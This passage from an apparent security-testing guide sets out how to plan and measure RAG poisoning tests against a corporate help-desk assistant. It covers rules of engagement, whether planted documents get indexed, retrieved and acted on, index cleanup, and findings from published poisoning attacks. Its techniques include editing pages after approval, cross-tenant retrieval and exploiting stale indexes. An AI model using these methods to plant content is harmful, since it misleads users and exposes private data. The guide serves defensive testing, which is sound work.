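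The deferral was probably sensible. A chatbot without access rights can still show people documents they shouldn't see, and R-6 covers that risk from the perspective of the administrator who uploads them. But the judgment of low feasibility applies to one environment at one time. If the help desk's test copy lacks permissions and the live system has them, a test on the copy can't find a mismatch. Nor can an assessment find one in a system that gains permissions later. A deferred scenario should therefore have a written reason and a condition that reopens it, such as "when the assistant begins to filter documents by user".

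### What the OWASP Top 10 can tell a planner

Planners use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, among other lists, to find scenarios. The third edition, which OWASP published in August 2026, has no separate entry for RAG poisoning, but a planted document can involve at least four of the existing entries.

| Rank in 2026 | Entry | Connection with RAG poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The planted document contains instructions |
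| 3 | Excessive agency | The assistant has tools or permissions that make a successful attack worse |
| 7 | Misinformation | The planted document leads to a false answer |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The attacker manipulates what the system retrieves |

According to SC Media, the ninth entry covers poisoned retrieval results and leaks between customers who share a system. A client who assumes that this entry covers all of RAG poisoning would wrongly conclude that the subject ranks second from last.

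The new edition is also the first to check practitioners' votes against recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

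The vote and the incident data differ most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the count could also be low because few attackers try or because victims don't report attacks. A company that finds a poisoned page in its private wiki has little reason to report it to a public vulnerability database, which mainly records flaws in products. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concludes from the low count that defences are working, but the data can't establish that. A client shouldn't use the count to argue for or against a test.

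The gap is reversed for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh. The entry covers wrong answers from any cause, including ones the model made up, so the incidents show that wrong answers lead to recorded harm, but not that poisoning is common. A team that looks only for injected instructions would be following the vote and ignoring the incidents.

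The list is therefore more useful for checking coverage than for setting the order of tests. The team can identify which entries a planted document could trigger in this system and score those scenarios for feasibility and impact at the client. Excessive agency is worth examining early wherever the assistant can take actions. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity as saying that votes and incidents match most clearly on that entry.

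### Outside access or assumed access

For each source, the scope has to specify either an outside-access test, in which the team starts with only what a real attacker would have, or an assumed-access test. OWASP advises limiting the damage a model can do when it follows the wrong instructions, and a client who has set such limits needs assumed-access tests of them.

For an outside-access test, the scope should specify which account the testers get and how many attempts they may make. A limit of one attempt, perhaps chosen to spare the reviewer's time, would make the control look much stronger than it is against a patient attacker. The limit should match the number of attempts a real outsider could make before someone noticed.

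Assumed access is the only proper choice for sources that belong to someone else. The help desk can't authorise edits to its VPN supplier's manual, and a test page there could reach the supplier's other customers. The team can instead ask the owner to put a marker in the index and label it as coming from the supplier, because the retriever or the model may treat an official manual differently from a wiki page. The test then shows what would happen if the supplier's site were compromised, but not how likely that is.

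### Staging or production

A staging system is a separate copy that real users don't touch. The team can repeat tests there, record everything and erase the results. It is the right place to test false answers and injected instructions, since no employee can act on them. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends choosing the live, staging or development environment separately for each component, which suits RAG because the stages of the pipeline carry different risks.

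The main weakness of a staging copy is its corpus. Suppose the live help desk has ten pages that match a VPN question better than the marker does, so the marker ranks eleventh. If the staging copy holds a random tenth of the corpus, it will contain one of those pages on average. With a top-k of five, the marker would then reach the model more than 99% of the time in staging and never in production. Staging can also understate the risk if the copy leaves out the users' most common wordings or the sources attackers could write to. A staging test of retrieval is only informative if the copy has the full corpus and the same parser, chunk size, reranker and permissions as production.

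A full copy also puts the company's confidential documents in a second place, often with weaker protection. The owner has to secure the copy as carefully as the original, or remove the sensitive sources and accept a less realistic ranking.

Testing in production is realistic, but it affects real users. Suppose employees ask 25 questions an hour about VPN passwords, and the marker reaches the model for 36% of them. In a two-hour test, the marker would be in the prompts for about 18 of the answers employees receive. Testing for less time or at night would reduce that number, but not to zero.

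A safer method is to give the marker permissions that let only test accounts retrieve it. The team can then use the live corpus and retriever without showing the marker to employees, as long as the permission filter works. The team should first test the filter in staging and find out when it runs. If the system picks its top five chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, the marker can displace a genuine page and make an employee's answer worse without appearing in it.

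Another precaution is to write the marker about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented printer model, so that employees are unlikely to ask about it. Because no other page in the corpus covers that printer, the marker will rank first when a tester asks about it. This test can show whether a document enters the index, but it can't be used to estimate how a poisoned VPN page would rank.

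Splitting the tests between staging and production works best for most clients. The team tests the answers in staging, where it can safely use documents written to change them. In production, it only checks whether inert markers enter the corpus and where they rank, with test accounts as the only readers. If the client rents the product and can't copy it, an isolated tenant (a separate customer area on the same live service) is a reasonable substitute for staging, though the owner still has to load it with a realistic corpus. If the client won't allow any production test, the findings should report insertion and ranking rates as results for the staging copy.

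### Rules of engagement

The rules turn these choices into limits that a tester can follow without interpreting them. Rules for the help desk might read as follows.

| Rule | At the help desk |
|---|---|
| Written consent | The owners of the assistant, the wiki and the ticket system each sign; the team checks the terms of the companies that host the index and the model |
| Environment | Tests of answers run in staging; only inert markers enter the live system |
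| Harmless markers | Each live marker has a unique code and a line that identifies it as a test, with no working link, phone number or instruction |
| Real users | Only two test accounts can retrieve a live marker |
| Third parties | Nobody edits the supplier's manual, Wikipedia or any other outside source |
| Logging | The team records each submission, query, ranked list, assembled prompt and answer, with times and versions |
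| Escalation contact | A named person with the power to delete pages is on call during every test, with a deputy |
| Stopping conditions | The team stops if a marker reaches a real employee, appears in a source outside the scope or triggers an action, or if it can't locate a copy |
| Removal plan | A register gives each marker's location, the person who will delete it and the deadline |

Telling people about a test in advance can distort its results. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises notifying the people affected and, where necessary, asking them to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts. This keeps a security team from investigating a false alarm. But if the wiki's reviewers know which page is the test, their decision to reject it is little evidence of how they would normally review pages. The red team should therefore tell the reviewers' manager, but not the reviewers, which page it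 is. Filters and alerts that form part of the defence should stay on. If the client insists on switching one off, the results apply only to the system without it.

For manual tests, the institute recommends recording every attack input and taking a screenshot of each success. It also advises repeating the same attack, since a language model may give a different answer each time. RAG tests also need records of the ranked list and the assembled prompt, because only these show whether a marker that had no effect failed to rank or reached the model and changed nothing. These logs will contain passages from confidential documents, so the rules should specify who can read them and when the team will destroy them.

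Testers also have to keep all discussion of markers in a channel that the assistant doesn't index. If a tester writes "marker 17 appeared in an answer" in a support ticket and the connector collects closed tickets, the marker's code enters the corpus a second time. Later searches will find the ticket, and the team may mistake it for the original page.

Someone must be able to act on the stopping conditions. The institute wants the team and the owner to agree on an escalation route before testing begins, and the team to report a critical vulnerability at once instead of saving it for the final report. At the help desk, a vulnerability that lets any outsider change the password-reset answer by email would count as critical. The owner could disconnect the ticket source that afternoon while the team continued testing the wiki.

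After the tests, the institute has the team announce that it has finished, ask for temporary accounts to be deleted and have any changed settings restored. A RAG team must also remove the documents it added. Deleting a wiki page may leave its chunks in the index, so the plan needs a way to confirm that each marker is gone from both the wiki and the index. The team should rehearse this with one marker first, so that the owner knows how long removal takes before deciding whether to allow more.

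## Testing whether outside content can enter and leave the index

To test P(indexed), the first factor in the formula, a team submits a marker and checks whether it reaches the index. A missing marker is evidence that a defence worked only if a reviewer rejected it. The connector may instead not have run yet, or the parser may have dropped the text.

### Following a marker from each source

The team submits a different marker through each source in scope so that it can tell which route a marker took into the index. At the help desk, a tester creates a wiki page, emails a ticket from an outside address, uploads a file through the staff form and saves another to a shared drive. If the assistant also crawls websites, the tester publishes a marker on a site the client owns.

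Some systems have a route into the index that the source list doesn't include. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, a program can add, update or delete files in a knowledge base without the usual sync, according to AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base*. Anyone with permission to do this could bypass the wiki's reviewer, so this route needs its own marker.

It also helps to put a different code in each of the marker's title, body, table and last paragraph. If only the title's code reaches the index, ingestion lost the rest. The team keeps a record for each marker, like this invented one for a wiki page.

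| Item | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Test account with an ordinary employee's rights | Shows which attackers the result applies to |
| Approval | None; the page went live at 10:02 | Shows whether anyone reviewed this version |
| Parsing result | Title and text kept, table missing | Shows what an attacker could get through in this format |
| Chunk identifiers | Two chunks, both linked to the page's ID | Lets the team find and delete every piece |
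| Access label | "All staff", though the page is open only to IT | Reveals a fault, since the index is more open than the wiki |
| Delay | In the index at 02:15 the next day | Tells the team how long to wait in later tests |

Much of this information is already in the system's logs. On Bedrock, AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs* shows a log entry for each document with its location, its status, the reasons for that status, and counts of chunks created, ignored, deleted or failed. The entry doesn't record who wrote or approved the document, so the team has to get those names from the wiki or the ticket system.

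The team should check for the marker by querying the index with administrator access. If it asks the assistant instead, it can't tell whether the marker is missing from the index or just ranked too low to be retrieved.

### When a marker doesn't appear

A missing marker can support four different findings.

| What happened | Evidence | What the team can report |
|---|---|---|
| A control blocked it | A logged refusal or rejection, and no chunks after a full indexing run | The control stopped this attempt |
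| The system hasn't indexed it yet | A status such as "pending", or no indexing run since the submission | No result yet |
| Parsing lost it | The run processed the file but created no chunks, or the chunks lack the code | This format failed, but another might work |
| The index holds it but hides it | An administrator can find the chunks and the test account can't | Insertion succeeded, and the access filter limited who could read it |

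Delay is the easiest of these to mistake for a defence. Microsoft states that Microsoft 365 Copilot indexes new files daily on SharePoint sites that two or more people can open. If a tester saves a file at a random time and checks four hours later, a once-a-day run will have happened in between only one time in six, so an unprotected site will usually seem to have blocked the file.

Copilot indexes changes to existing files immediately, according to the same page. An attacker who can edit an existing page may therefore get text into the index sooner than one who must create a new page, so the team should test both methods.

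Measured delays can differ greatly from documented ones. In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), University of Texas researchers added documents to a live copy of Copilot, then repeatedly asked it the same question. In the main tests, the answer changed after 74 to 712 seconds, and the delay grew with the number of related documents. These times include retrieval and answering and come from a 2024 version of the product, so they are a poor guide to how long a team should wait today.

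A control marker helps explain why a test marker didn't reach the index. The tester submits both at the same time, through the same source and in the same format, but submits the control from an account whose pages the owner has already approved. If only the control arrives, delay and parsing are unlikely explanations. If neither arrives, the team can't tell whether the reviewer blocked the test marker.

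If the parser drops a marker, the tester should resubmit the text as a plain page. A parser that drops tables offers little protection, because an attacker can put the same false phone number in a sentence instead.

A sync can copy a document's text into the index but fail to copy or update its access label. AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* warns that the service ignores a metadata file whose name doesn't match its document. If the client keeps access labels in those files, a page could enter the index without one. In a question on AWS's support forum, *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base Incremental Sync Issues*, a user posted a log with seven failed metadata updates and no known cause. One user's log can't show how common the fault is, but it is easy to test for. The tester restricts access to a marker after the system has indexed it, runs a sync and checks whether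 the label in the index has changed.

### Evidence that each control worked

A control has to block prohibited content and let legitimate content through. A wiki that rejects every submission because its form is broken would meet only the first requirement.

| Control | Test | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Try to add and edit pages from an account without editing rights, through the website and any programming interface | The system logs a refusal, and an account with the right role succeeds |
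| Review before indexing | Leave one marker awaiting approval during a full indexing run, and edit another that a reviewer has approved | The index has no chunks from the waiting page and keeps the approved version of the edited one |
| Source labels | Submit a page that names an invented department as its author | Each chunk's label gives the real account and source |
| Tenant separation | Put a marker in one tenant and look for it from another | Only the first tenant's account can retrieve it |
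| Version history | Change a marker twice, then restore the first version | The history gives the writer and time of each change, and the index returns to the first version |

The most important review test is editing an approved page. An attacker could submit a harmless page, wait for approval and then change the phone number. If the wiki reviews only new pages, nobody would check the change.

Testing tenant separation takes more than one query, because each way of reading a document can have its own fault. In *Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, published on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, the engineer 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) built a small system with invented documents and reached another company's private policy in three ways. The search function accepted whatever tenant the request named. A cache that stored results by question alone gave one customer's results to another. The system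 also returned any document to a user who supplied its ID.

The exercise gives a tester three routes to try, but it doesn't show how often commercial products leak, because the engineer built those faults in deliberately. The repaired version takes the tenant from the server's record of the user, includes the tenant and user in the cache key, and checks permission again whenever it loads a document from the cache or by ID.

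### The stale-index experiment

A deleted or withdrawn page can stay in the index. Eric (2026) demonstrated this with an invented refund policy in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, another iThome post. The approved version allowed refunds for 30 days. An outside editor changed the limit to 180 days without review. Eric deliberately let that version into the corpus, later withdrew the edit at the source, and finally rebuilt the corpus.

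The experiment sampled four states, with five runs in each.

| State | Valid policy at the source | Policy in the corpus | Runs in which the 180-day policy reached the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Withdrawn, corpus not rebuilt | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Withdrawn, corpus rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

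In the third state, the model was still receiving the withdrawn policy, but an owner who checked only the source would have concluded that the problem was over.

All 20 runs matched predictions that Eric had recorded beforehand, but they were in effect one demonstration per state. The five runs in each state differed only in the random seed for the model's wording, and retrieval was deterministic, so the document's path had to be the same each time. The system held a single synthetic document, matched keywords, returned only the top result and had no vector database. Eric created the stale state by not running the rebuild, so the "5 of 5" result doesn't measure how often real systems fail to update.

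### Deletion in deployed systems

Product documentation shows that the same fault can occur in commercial systems. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, a program called an indexer copies content from a source into the index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that the indexer detects new and changed files automatically but doesn't track deletions. The owner has to set up a deletion policy before the first run. If the owner adds one later, documents deleted before then stay in the index, even after a reset.

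The policy also doesn't cover one-to-many indexing, in which one source file produces several search documents, so the team should find out whether the client's chunking works that way. In the 2024 forum post *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree described a setup with two indexes, one for whole documents and one for their chunks. Deleted files disappeared from the first index, but their chunks stayed in the second. Bedrock removes deleted documents from its vector store only when someone runs a sync.

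*ConfusedPilot* reports that Copilot, a live product, kept using deleted documents for about 42 seconds in one test and 164 seconds in another. When only the text was removed and the document was kept, Copilot used the old information for longer, about 74 and 183 seconds. A team that removes a false sentence from a page therefore needs to test that edit separately from deleting the page.

Vector databases seem to handle deletion well when they receive the right instruction. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 deletion trials on five databases, waiting two to five seconds after deletion on three of them. None of the five returned a deleted record in its top 40 results. This suggests that the connector is more likely to fail, since it has to detect the deletion and pass on the correct chunk IDs.

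Mukkuzhi and colleagues also claim that deleted records still influence retrieval, because the average position of the top five results shifted after each deletion. This is weak evidence, since replacing the top result with another changes the average anyway, and a complete rebuild without the record produced the same shift. A client shouldn't take changed search results as a sign that a marker is still in the index.

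A success message from the database is also weak evidence that a document was deleted. Azure AI Search returns the same success code for deleting a document that never existed, so a mistyped ID looks like a completed deletion. Microsoft recommends looking up the document afterwards; the lookup should return "not found".

### Copies outside the index

If the assistant keeps an answer cache, which stores finished replies and reuses them for similar questions, it may still return a poisoned answer after the index is clean. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes reusing an answer only if the questions are similar, the old and new chunks overlap enough, any chunk in both sets has the same version, and the new chunks support the old answer.

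The version check can't catch a deleted marker, because it compares only chunks that are in both sets. If the marker was one of five chunks and another has replaced it, the two sets share four of six distinct chunks, an overlap of 0.67. Whether the cache still returns the old answer then depends on the thresholds for overlap and support. A simpler cache may not check. Testers should therefore repeat their earlier questions word for word after deletion, and also try new wordings.

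Summaries can preserve deleted text too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 chat histories and then deleted only the original records. On a scale where zero means no leakage, the memory store that leaked most scored 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores, and purging everything brought them to zero. The audit covered assistants' memory, not document collections, but a RAG system that indexes summaries has the same weakness.

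Graph-based RAG makes removal even harder because it merges facts from many documents into a network of linked entities. *Lightfoot* (2026) reviewed 17 open-source frameworks of this kind. Five offered document deletion, but none of the five documented or tested whether the result matched a graph that had never contained the document. The owner may have to rebuild the graph to be sure the document's content is gone.

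Deleted vectors can also remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a ChromaDB database and recovered all 500 vectors from the index file, although ordinary queries no longer returned them. Reading that file requires direct access to storage, and a harmless marker contains no secrets. Restoring a backup made before the deletion is a bigger concern here, because it would bring the marker back as a live document.

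None of these sources measures how often deletion fails across deployed systems, so each assessment has to test its own.

### Checklist for removing test material

The team should run its searches once before deleting anything. A search that can't find the marker while it is there proves nothing afterwards.

1. **Sources:** Delete every marker and attachment, including copies in recycle bins. Restore any page the team edited, and record what remains in its version history.
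2. **Stray mentions:** Search tickets, shared notes and crawled pages for the marker codes.
3. **Chunks:** Look up every recorded chunk ID and expect "not found". Then search for the codes, in case the system made chunks that the team didn't record.
4. **Derived text:** Delete or regenerate any summary or graph entry built from a marker.
5. **Other copies:** Repeat the searches on every replica, secondary index and staging system.
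6. **Caches:** From the same test accounts, repeat the questions that once returned a marker. If a code reappears, clear the cache and ask again.
7. **Conversations:** Delete the test chats and anything the assistant saved to memory from them.
8. **Re-ingestion:** Run a full sync and repeat the searches. If a marker returns, a copy still exists in some source.
9. **Backups:** List the backups that contain markers and their expiry dates, and add a clean-up step to the restore procedure.
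10. **Sign-off:** Have the system's owner repeat a sample of the searches and sign a list of anything that remains, such as logs the team has agreed to keep.

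## Testing whether planted content is retrieved

Once a marker is in the index, the team can measure P(retrieved | indexed), the second factor in the formula, by asking the system a set of questions and counting how often the marker reaches the model. The result depends as much on the questions as on the marker, so the team should collect the questions before writing the marker.

### Building a fair set of questions

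The best questions are ones that employees have already asked. The team can get these from the help desk, which has the assistant's logs and closed tickets, and use them once someone has removed the personal details. If the assistant hasn't launched yet, the team can have a few employees type what they would ask in a given situation, such as when the VPN rejects their password. The person who writes the marker shouldn't also write the questions, because the two texts would then share words that a real attacker could only guess.

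Each question needs several phrasings, because one employee might type "How do I reset my VPN password?" and another "vpn pw expired". A language model can produce more phrasings with little effort, but someone should check that each one still means the same thing, and add some that are short or misspelled.

Follow-up questions need separate entries. A question like "And how do I reset it?" depends on an earlier one, so many assistants rewrite it as a full question before they search. The team should log the rewritten version, since the retriever uses that text. Yin and colleagues did not test query rewriting, but they list it among the components that could strengthen or weaken an attack.

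A set for the help desk might look like this:

| Group | Size | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions | 20 | The wording the marker's author had in mind | Shows the attacker's best case |
| Rephrasings | 100, five per question | "vpn pw expired" | Shows what happens when employees use their own words |
| Neighbouring questions | 20 | "Does the VPN work on my phone?" | Shows how far the marker spreads within its topic |
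| Unrelated questions | 20 | "When does the canteen open?" | Should never retrieve the marker |

The last two groups are controls. If a VPN marker turns up for the canteen question, the corpus may be too small for a realistic test, or the search may be faulty. The team should also run the whole set once before inserting the marker and save the results. Any hit in that run is a counting error, and the team can later compare the saved results with the test results to see which genuine pages the marker pushed out.

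Finally, the team should ask the same questions from accounts with different access rights, because permissions also affect which documents compete with the marker. Suppose ten VPN pages rank above the marker, leaving it outside a top-k of five. If a contractor can open only four of those pages, and the system removes forbidden pages before ranking the rest, the marker comes fifth for the contractor and reaches the model. Having less access can therefore make a user more exposed to planted content. Published studies are little help here because they mostly use public question sets, which have no user permissions.

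### Where to count an exposure

For a set of questions, the exposure rate at top-k is

Exposure@k = (questions for which at least one marker chunk is among the k chunks the model receives) ÷ (all questions in the set)

The value of k has to accompany the result. On the same ranked lists, exposure at ten can't be lower than exposure at five.

The point of measurement matters even more. Yin and colleagues altered product descriptions that had ranked tenth, using seven different attacks, and ran 200 shopping queries with each of two retrievers. One retriever ranked by keywords, with a standard formula called BM25, and the other by semantic similarity. Averaged over the seven attacks, the altered descriptions got this far:

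| Retriever | Among the ten candidates sent to the reranker | Among the five sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 77.0% | 26.8% |
| Semantic | 82.8% | 31.3% |

A team that counted at the retriever would have reported a retrieval rate of about 80%, although the model received fewer than a third of the altered descriptions. The right place to count is therefore the assembled prompt. The links under an answer are a poor substitute, since a model can use a chunk without citing it.

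A vector search on an unchanged index usually returns the same list for the same question, so one run per question and account is often enough. If a language model rewrites the questions or reranks the results, the list can vary, so the team should repeat at least some of the questions.

### Chunk size and wording

Chunking can separate the part of a planted page that matches the question from the part that would do the harm. If one chunk has the title "Resetting your VPN password" and the next has the test sentence, the retriever may return only the first. Counting that as an exposure would be a mistake, because a real attacker would have gained nothing. The team should record which chunk the retriever returned and count an exposure only if that chunk includes the test sentence.

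*Confundo*, the 2026 paper whose attacker can't query the target system, tested four earlier attacks on a system with 128-token chunks (roughly 100 words) and a top-k of three. The paper attributes much of their weakness to chunking, which earlier evaluations had largely avoided by using very short documents. Even with exact questions, the best of the four succeeded on only 54% of those about the Harry Potter books when the model was Llama3-8B. Paraphrasing the questions cut the earlier attacks' success rates by a further 40–50%. This cut is evidently relative, since the paper's introduction describes effectiveness falling by half, so a 54% success rate would drop to around 27–32%. These figures measure wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the loss happened at retrieval.

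Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the effect of chunking on retrieval. They divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document, so a result of 1 means that chunking did not lower the score. For three earlier attacks, the median was about 0.7 with chunks of 512 characters and about 0.3 with chunks of 128. But 128 characters is about 20 words, far less than *Confundo*'s 128 tokens. Anyone who applies these results to a client's system should first check whether its chunk size is measured in characters or tokens.

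The effect of rephrasing also differs between studies. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that rewrites each question before the search. It reduced the success of three kinds of planted text by only 10–13% in relative terms, far less than the 40–50% in *Confundo*. Yang and colleagues planted five texts per question where *Confundo* planted one, and their system had a reranker that had already removed many of the planted texts. Either difference could explain the gap. A team therefore can't estimate its success rate for rephrased questions by applying a standard reduction to its result for exact questions.

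### Competing documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much competing documents weaken an attack. It tested 100 target questions per category of attack, with a top-k of five, on the original question sets and on expanded versions that added 5 or 30 correct texts per question. The results below are for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack, on Natural Questions, a public set of questions people typed into Google.

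| Correct texts added per question | Attack success rate | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.48 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.19 |

Retrieval F1 combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that the system retrieves. A score of 1 means the system retrieved every planted text and nothing else.

The drop is large, but the added texts were unusually hard to outrank. The benchmark put the target question at the start of each one, which helps a text rank, and few wiki pages open with the exact wording of an employee's question. Thirty ordinary pages would probably push out fewer planted texts.

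F1 also differs from the exposure rate, which is the share of prompts that contain at least one planted text. If the attacker plants five texts per question and the system retrieves five, an F1 of 0.19 means that prompts contain about one planted text on average. The exposure rate can range from 19% to 95%, depending on whether the planted texts cluster in a few prompts or spread across many.

The benchmark is a reason to test help desk topics with different amounts of genuine coverage. The VPN may have ten pages and a newly installed door-entry system only one. An attacker who can choose the topic would pick the door-entry system, and an average over well-documented topics would not show that weakness.

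### Keyword and semantic search together

Hybrid search often merges its keyword and semantic rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and adds them up. A marker that ranks first in the semantic list and fortieth in the keyword list scores about 0.026, which puts it below a genuine page that ranks fifth in both and scores about 0.031.

- Marker: 1/61 + 1/100 ≈ 0.026
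- Genuine page: 1/65 + 1/65 ≈ 0.031

The genuine page ranks higher overall, even though the marker came first in one of the lists. Hybrid search therefore puts text that ranks well under only one method at a disadvantage. This may explain a result in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), where a simple mix of BM25 and vector search blocked every attack that used two planted documents mathematically tuned for retrieval.

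That result doesn't extend to planted text in general. A plainly written page about resetting VPN passwords uses the words employees use and has the right meaning, so it can rank well in both lists. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that planted text built around the question alone reached 100% exposure with one semantic retriever on both datasets. It also found that the same match with the question accounted for most of the damage to BM25 rankings. According to the study, its figures describe retrieval and don't estimate attack success.

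The choice of retriever seems to matter less. On the 55 queries that Yin and colleagues ran with both retrievers, it made a negligible difference for six of the seven attacks. For the seventh, semantic search raised exposure by about 20 percentage points.

### Rerankers

A reranker can remove a planted chunk only if it receives more candidates than it passes on. *Confundo* found that reranking had little effect, but its reranker only reordered the retrieved entries and didn't drop any. The system Yang and colleagues tested retrieves 100 candidates and keeps five, so its reranker drops 95.

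The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, used 500 questions from each of three public datasets and planted five texts per question. The table gives results for Natural Questions with the MiniLM reranker and the Llama3-8B model. The last two columns follow from the published F1 scores. Because there are five planted texts and five places in the prompt, multiplying F1 by five gives the average number of planted texts that reach it.

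| Planted text | Success without reranker | Success with reranker | Planted texts in prompt, without | Planted texts in prompt, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false text | 37.0% | 27.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| CorruptRAG-AS, a later attack | 85.8% | 3.0% | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| The study's own new attack | 82.2% | 72.2% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The reranker almost entirely stopped CorruptRAG-AS, the strongest attack without it. Plain false text, written with no attempt to make it rank, lost much less of its effectiveness. Its success rate was under half of CorruptRAG-AS's without the reranker and about nine times CorruptRAG-AS's with it. A team that tests only elaborate published attacks could therefore miss a simple page that gets through.

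The setup also favoured the reranker. Yang and colleagues trained it on questions from the same field as the test, and they appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a planted text that already includes the question. A client using an off-the-shelf reranker without this step shouldn't expect the same protection.

Some rerankers are language models, and planted instructions can influence them. When Yin and colleagues bypassed the retriever, adding a fixed instruction to a product description moved it from tenth place to about fourth on average. In the full pipeline, the same instruction made the description a weaker match for the query. Only 59% of these descriptions were still retrieved, and about 20% reached the model.

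### What the failure of an old attack means

These studies support the conclusion that simplified tests exaggerate the danger of a given attack. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, three earlier attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time against a retriever alone, but 12–37% of the time once the system also chunked and reranked documents. Yin and colleagues conclude that the threat to product recommendations is narrower than earlier work suggested.

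A realistic test of an old attack can also make a system look safer than it is. *Confundo* warns of a "false sense of security" among people who try published attacks on their own systems and see weak results. Nie and colleagues' new attack still succeeded 89–96% of the time in the full pipeline. Yang and colleagues reached 63% on Natural Questions with a version of their attack that used no knowledge of the reranker.

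Both conclusions can be right, because the first is about a particular text and the second is about the system. If PoisonedRAG fails at the help desk, the team has still learned little about whether an attacker could succeed with text written for a system with a reranker.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Confundo*, Nie and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues each present a new attack, which looks better if older attacks do badly in the chosen setup. Yin and colleagues, who did not present a new attack, found a smaller drop. Average success fell from 28.5% to 21.4% with keyword search and from 31.5% to 24.0% with semantic search. One of the seven attacks did slightly better in the full pipeline.

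A team can estimate an insider's exposure rate from the logs alone, without planting text or building a stronger attack. For each question, it counts the genuine chunks in the prompt that come from pages an ordinary employee could edit. An edited page may keep most of its ranking, so the insider doesn't have to get a new page to outrank existing ones. If one editable page reaches the model for 70 of 100 rephrased questions, an insider who alters a sentence on it could have an exposure rate of around 70%, even if a new marker page is rarely retrieved.

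### Which exposure rate to report

Suppose the help desk's marker reaches the model for 18 of the 20 exact questions and 45 of the 100 rephrasings.

| Questions | Exposed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Rephrased | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Both together | 63 of 120 | 52.5% |

The main figure should be 45%, because most employees will use their own words. The report should give the 90% beside it, labelled as the result when an employee uses the wording the attacker expected. If the team can tell from the logs how often employees use each kind of wording, it can weight the two rates accordingly.

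The report should omit the combined rate of 52.5%, because it depends on how many rephrasings the team happened to write. If the two underlying rates stayed the same, the combined rate would be 67.5% with one rephrasing per question and about 49% with ten.

The 45 exposures could also come from nine questions for which all five rephrasings retrieved the marker, or from all 20 questions with two or three rephrasings each. In the first case, the owner has nine topics to fix and eleven with no exposures. The report should therefore give the number of questions with at least one exposure, and any confidence interval has to account for phrasings of the same question not being independent tests.

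The finding might then read: "At a top-k of five, the marker was in the assembled prompt for 45 of 100 rephrased questions and 18 of 20 exact ones. We asked the questions from an ordinary employee's account, on a staging copy with the full corpus. For 14 of the 20 questions, at least one rephrasing put the marker in the prompt. None of the 20 unrelated questions did."

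## Testing what retrieved content can cause

Once planted text reaches the model, the model may repeat it, act on it or ignore it, so the formula's last factor, P(effect | retrieved), needs its own test. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the target question, the retriever returned them every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions. Plain false statements made up only about half of the retrieved texts but produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time.

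### Isolating the model's response

An assumed-access test isolates this stage if the logs show whether each assembled prompt contained the marker. Only runs in which the marker was present count towards P(effect | retrieved).

The team also runs every question without the marker, as a control. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the system answered only 70–83% of the target questions correctly with no planted text.

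| Marker in the prompt | Expected effect in the outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No result for this stage |
| Yes | No | The model didn't act on this text in this run |
| Yes | Yes | The text probably had an effect, if the control run shows none |
| No | Yes | Something else is responsible, such as a cached answer or a logging fault |

If the marker rarely ranks high enough, the owner can pin it to a fixed position in the top-k results. The finding should mention the pinning, because the marker's position and the passages around it may affect how the model responds.

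### Harmless stand-ins

The team can show each kind of harm with something that hurts nobody.

| Harm | Stand-in | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gets a false answer | A fictitious fact, such as an invented VPN error code | The invented code appears in the answer |
| Private data leaks | A dummy record for an employee who doesn't exist | The record's unique code appears in an answer or an outgoing request it shouldn't be in |
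| The assistant takes an unwanted action | A disabled tool that only logs requests | The log shows a request that the user didn't make |

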